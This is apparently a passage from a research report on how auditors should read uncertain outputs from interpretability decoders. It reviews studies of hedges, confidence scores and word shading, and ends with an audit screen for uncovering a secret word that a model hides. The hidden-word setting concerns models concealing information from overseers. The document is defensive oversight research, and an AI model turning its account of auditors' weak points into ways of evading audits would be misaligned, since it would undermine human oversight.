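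The same hedges could do harm if the AI were right 90% of the time, because they would push people towards a less accurate source. They would also do little for an auditor who has no other way to check a claim.

Hedges had some drawbacks. People took about 23 seconds longer over an answer with an impersonal hedge than over one without, although the groups' average times did not differ significantly. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges). An auditor who stops using a decoder avoids any mistakes it might cause, but also misses the leads it could have provided.

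The exact wording of a hedge also matters. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". Every percentage in the paper's full list of phrases is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so some of the differences between similar phrases may be due to chance. Even so, a tool that switches between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" for variety could unintentionally change how much people rely on it.

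Hedges are more useful when they reflect how reliable each answer is, as when Steyvers and colleagues matched explanations to a model's internal confidence. A decoder's own hedges can't be relied on for this, because "likely" in an NLA's answer may describe what text comes next rather than how reliable the answer is. Software could instead add a fixed phrase to each answer based on its agreement rate.

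### Explaining why the system is unsure

Readers can't tell from a hedge what to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons for an AI's uncertainty would help more. They asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims from fact-checking sites. For each claim, the workers saw the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, another read reasons for its verdict, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. The workers then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

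| | Reasons for uncertainty | Reasons for the verdict | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a wrong verdict | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Did not use a right verdict | 28.6% | 23.9% | 27.2% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People over-relied on the AI slightly less and under-relied on it slightly more when they saw reasons for uncertainty, and the reverse was true when they saw reasons for the verdict. The acceptance gap was between 37 and 39 points in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often people used the AI's verdict. Warren and colleagues suggest that the evidence documents made up for differences between the explanations, because people could check the claims themselves.

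The uncertainty explanations were also hard to follow. For example, the AI labelled as false, with 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation listed one piece of text that raised this certainty and two that lowered it, one of which was just a match between the phrases "expended to" and "invested in building". Some participants found such explanations contradictory.

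The percentage was confusing too. The software calculated certainty from how evenly the AI's probability was spread over the possible verdicts, so "false, 31%" did not mean that the verdict had a 31% chance of being right. A reader could therefore wrongly conclude from it that the claim was probably true.

Choosing to do more research took participants no extra work, since they could then move on to the next claim. For an auditor, the same choice might mean days of work, and people facing that work might accept more verdicts than these participants did. The study also limited everyone to five minutes per claim, so it can't show how long people would spend on each kind of explanation without a limit.

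### Numbers beside the text

In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether an AI had correctly answered questions about photos they couldn't see. They read each question, the AI's answer and its written explanation, and could reply that they were unsure. They were in much the same position as an auditor reading about an activation, who also can't see what the AI is describing.

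In one example, the question was what time of day a photo showed. The AI answered "noon", citing a clock and shadows that suggested the sun was at its highest. The explanation sounds reasonable, but the correct answer was "afternoon".

The researchers calculated two scores to expose explanations like this one. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turned the explanation's claims about the photo into yes-or-no questions and answered them using the photo. The score is the share of questions it answered "yes", which was 0.50 for the noon explanation.

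Contrastiveness measures how well an explanation rules out the other answers. Software hides any mention of the answers in the explanation, and a model then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one. If $p_0$ is the support for the AI's own answer and the sum covers all the possible answers, the score is

$$\frac{p_0}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The noon explanation supported "noon" at 0.98, but it also supported "afternoon" at 0.72 and "morning" at 0.01, which gives a contrastiveness of about 0.57. The combined score is 0.50 × 0.57, or about 0.29.

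Each group had thirty people, and each person judged ten answers, half of which were wrong. The table gives the results for one of the two sets of photos.

| | Explanation only | With a random score | With the combined score | With the fidelity score | With fidelity in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 60.7% | 50.7% | 45.3% | 58.7% | 45.3% |
| Right answers rejected | 14.0% | 18.0% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
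| Unsure | 8.7% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Correct, when not unsure | 59.1% | 59.9% | 70.2% | 62.9% | 68.6% |

The combined score reduced over-reliance by 15.4 points and under-reliance by 5.3 points, and raised accuracy by 11.1 points. This is the best result here for showing a number beside fluent text, because people made fewer errors of both kinds. Each group had only 30 people, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

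The random score, though meaningless, lowered over-reliance by 10 points, nearly two-thirds as much as the combined score did. But it also made people reject more right answers and reply "unsure" more often, and their accuracy hardly changed. A study that measured only over-reliance would have made the random score seem effective.

A list of checked details worked better than the fidelity score alone. The list showed which of the explanation's details the checking model had confirmed and which it had not. People who saw the list accepted 45.3% of the wrong answers, while those who saw the score accepted 58.7%. On photos taken by blind people, they accepted 42.0% with the list, 44.7% with the score, and 55.3% with only the explanation. But naming the other answers that an explanation might support worked less well than giving the contrastiveness score, because people rejected 16.0% of right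 answers instead of 8.7%.

People responded to the combined score in much the same way whether it was labelled as confidence in the explanation, fidelity or contrastiveness. Auditors may likewise read an agreement rate as the chance that the answer is true, whatever the caption.

A supplementary study suggests that the explanations needed a warning because they made people more willing to judge the AI's answers, but not reliably better at judging them. Seven groups judged the same set of photos, seeing the AI's answer first without an explanation and then with one. Across the groups, people were unsure 63% to 86% of the time before reading the explanation and 17% to 38% of the time afterwards. Among those who gave a verdict, accuracy rose in some groups and fell in others.

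He and colleagues didn't measure how much time the scores added. They made everyone wait ten seconds longer than it takes to read the explanation, and paid or deducted a small bonus for each answer. Auditors in a hurry might look only at the score.

Auditors could calculate a fidelity score for a decoder's claims about the input text, because a second model can check those claims against the text. They couldn't do this for a claim about what the audited model believes, because a second model can't confirm it just by inspecting the activation.

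### Marks within the text

A single score for a whole passage can't show which of its statements are accurate and which are invented. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty. The 192 participants, who all had university degrees and did not work in medicine, answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them.

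Four groups saw the same AI answers. The first saw no uncertainty information. The second also saw a bar showing the AI's self-reported uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. The fourth saw red shading on individual words, darker where the AI had given the word a lower probability.

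| | No uncertainty | One bar | Diagram of steps | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Rejected right answers | 17.3% | 23.4% | 18.0% | 11.4% |
| Correct overall | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so the acceptance gap stayed at 31 points. None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy or how long they took. The breakdown into right and wrong answers is less reliable than the overall results, because the figures in the paper's text and one of its tables don't match. For example, the share of wrong answers accepted without uncertainty information is 51.7% in the text but 47.2% in the table.

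The shading was meant to encourage doubt but may have reduced it, because most of the text had little or no shading. If readers assume that the software has checked the pale sentences, they will find errors in those sentences more believable. Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this explanation. Some participants found the shading helpful for deciding what to verify, but opinions of it were more divided than opinions of the bar or the diagram.

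Shading based on word probabilities can also mislead readers. An AI choosing between "huge" and "vast" may give each a low probability even though the sentence is true either way, and it may give a high probability to every word of a familiar falsehood. This matters less for a decoder's one-word answer, since the word is the claim, and the oracles' answer probabilities did separate right answers from wrong ones. An NLA writes a passage, so its uncertainty needs to be marked on whole claims.

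Other researchers have had more promising results with similar marks. Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted uncertain parts of AI-written code, and *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an experiment that highlighted doubtful car measurements in an AI's search results. Kim and colleagues read both studies as support for displaying uncertainty, particularly when the estimates are well calibrated. However, the researchers in the car experiment had arranged for the AI to have low confidence in a query that often produced mistakes, and auditors can't arrange for a decoder to be uncertain where it is likely to be wrong.

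### Making readers check

Displays of uncertainty depend on readers acting on them. Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the AI's advice by requiring them to look at a case and make their own prediction first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied this approach, and Warren and colleagues include it among the methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves.

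Asking people for a first answer is easiest when they know enough to have an opinion. Kim and colleagues did not ask for one in their hedging study because they did not expect people to know the answers to the medical questions. An auditor may have a useful guess about what a model is hiding after reading a hundred transcripts, but would only be making one up after just opening the files.

Committing to an answer can also make people less willing to change it. The trivia teams, who also answered first, rarely gave up a right answer but often kept a wrong one when an AI gave the same answer. Answering first may therefore reduce an auditor's over-reliance on a decoder when its output contradicts their answer, but increase it when the two agree.

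Listing sources in a response gives readers something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had people think aloud as they answered factual and maths questions with ChatGPT, to see which features of its responses affected their reliance. Warren and colleagues report that people in that study relied less on wrong answers when the response listed sources, and that visible inconsistencies within a response could also reduce this reliance.

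Yet people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Many must have judged the answers without reading the sources, perhaps because the mere sight of reputable-looking links reassured them. The researchers had made sure that these sources were accurate, but a decoder can invent quotations, which could falsely reassure readers. The software should therefore copy any quoted passage from the real input.

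People check more when checking is easy. Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The rate was lower for people who had written reasons to read, as the earlier table shows. Villavicencio and colleagues found a similar drop with their diagram. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those with no uncertainty information, and searched the web less often.

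People can therefore rely on a detailed account of an AI's uncertainty instead of checking its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answers without looking elsewhere. But people who saw the diagram were no more accurate than the other participants, so the extra detail did not make up for what they might have learned by checking.

### When a bad number is worse than no number

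The smaller Gemma oracle from the secret-word experiments reported a confidence of 100 for almost every answer, although only 22% of its free-text answers were right. In an invented example, a reader sees 100 of its answers, 22 right and 78 wrong, and accepts 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or about 13 right answers and 31 wrong ones. The software then adds "confidence: 100%" to every answer, and the reader accepts 90% of both kinds, or about 20 right answers and 70 wrong ones. The reader now accepts seven more right answers but 39 more wrong ones, and the acceptance gap between right and wrong answers has fallen from 20 points to zero.

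A fluent sentence makes this mistake easier because the number looks like separate support for it. The same decoder produced both the sentence and the number, so the reader is counting one source twice. A number can also discourage further checks, since few people would spend a day testing a claim that already has a score of 100%.

The evidence that bad numbers do this is suggestive but not strong. The bar in the medical study showed the AI's own estimate, which is often too confident. People who saw it accepted slightly more wrong answers and rejected more right ones, but their overall accuracy was not significantly lower. Accuracy also stayed about the same when the photo explanations came with a random score.

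He et al. also showed four differently calculated scores under the same label. People made better decisions when the score had a lower calibration error, and that error accounted for about 60% of the variation in their accuracy. Four scores are too few to show how strong this relationship is in general, but the result fits the finding that people respond to the number rather than its label.

Good calibration alone isn't enough. If a decoder gave the same accurate "41%" with every answer, over-reliance would probably fall, but under-reliance would rise because readers still couldn't tell which answers to trust.

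### One audit screen

Suppose an auditor has both an activation oracle and an NLA and wants to know what word a model is hiding. The following screen combines the designs above, using invented results.

| Part of the screen | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| A question before anything else | "What do you think the word is, and how sure are you?" |
| The oracle's answer | "blue" |
| Agreement rate | 12 of 20 samples; on models with known words, 31 of 50 such answers were right |
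| Rival answers | "moon" (4 samples), "secret" (3), blank (1), or none of these |
| Recurring claim from the NLA | The text hints at a colour (8 of 10 tokens) |
| Isolated claim from the NLA | The text quotes a sea shanty (1 of 10 tokens) |
| Probe for "blue" | Above the alarm threshold |

No published experiment appears to have tested any part of this screen with auditors. Studies of other readers support some parts, but for others the only evidence is that the underlying measurement is informative.

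The opening question appears before the answer so that the auditor can form an independent view to compare with it. This follows the design Buçinca and colleagues studied. The auditor can reply "no idea", because a forced guess would give them a belief to defend. An auditor who guessed "blue" should treat the oracle's answer with particular care.

The agreement rate needs the track record beside it because "12 of 20" looks like a 60% chance of being right, which is accurate only if answers with similar agreement have been right about 60% of the time. The invented record of 31 out of 50 is 62%, but with so few tests the true figure could easily be anywhere from 48% to 74%. The screen therefore shows the counts instead of "62.0%", which would look too precise. The record applies only to answers sampled at the same temperature.

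Online workers used a confidence score well when it was a frequency and matched the AI's accuracy, as in the income experiment. Nobody has tested how readers respond to a decoder's agreement rate. The software can also ask the oracle the same question with unrelated activations and warn the auditor if "blue" is still the top answer.

Showing rival answers lets readers see that the oracle is inconsistent, which seemed to help ChatGPT's users. The evidence is mixed, because naming the alternatives made people reject more correct answers in the photo study. The option "none of these" matters because the secret word can be missing from all 20 samples, as it often was in the tests with known words.

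The labels on the NLA's claims describe how often each claim recurs across nearby tokens. Recurring claims about the input text were more often true, but readers have not yet seen these labels. The closest support for the labels is that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they read which details a model had confirmed. Recurrence is weaker evidence than confirmation, because neighbouring activations can lead to the same error. The screen labels both recurring and isolated claims, so that no claim looks approved just because it is unlabelled.

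**The probe** is available only because the oracle suggested a word to test. Suppose that on similar models it raises an alarm for 80% of those hiding "blue" and 10% of the others. An alarm is then eight times as likely if the answer is right. The track record gives odds of 62 to 38 that it is right, and the alarm raises them to

$$\frac{62}{38} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 13$$

or a probability of about 93%. If the probe had stayed silent, the probability would have fallen to about 27%. Both figures assume that the probe and the oracle make independent mistakes. A conversation about the sky and the sea could mislead both of them, in which case the alarm would add much less than the calculation suggests. The screen should therefore not print "93%" unless the team has tested the two tools together.

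Seven items may already be too many, given how little the interactive explanation tools helped machine-learning practitioners. But if some items are hidden behind links, most people won't click to see them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the answer, its track record and the competing answers visible beside the input text, and to add the NLA's claims and the probe when the auditor decides the lead is worth pursuing.
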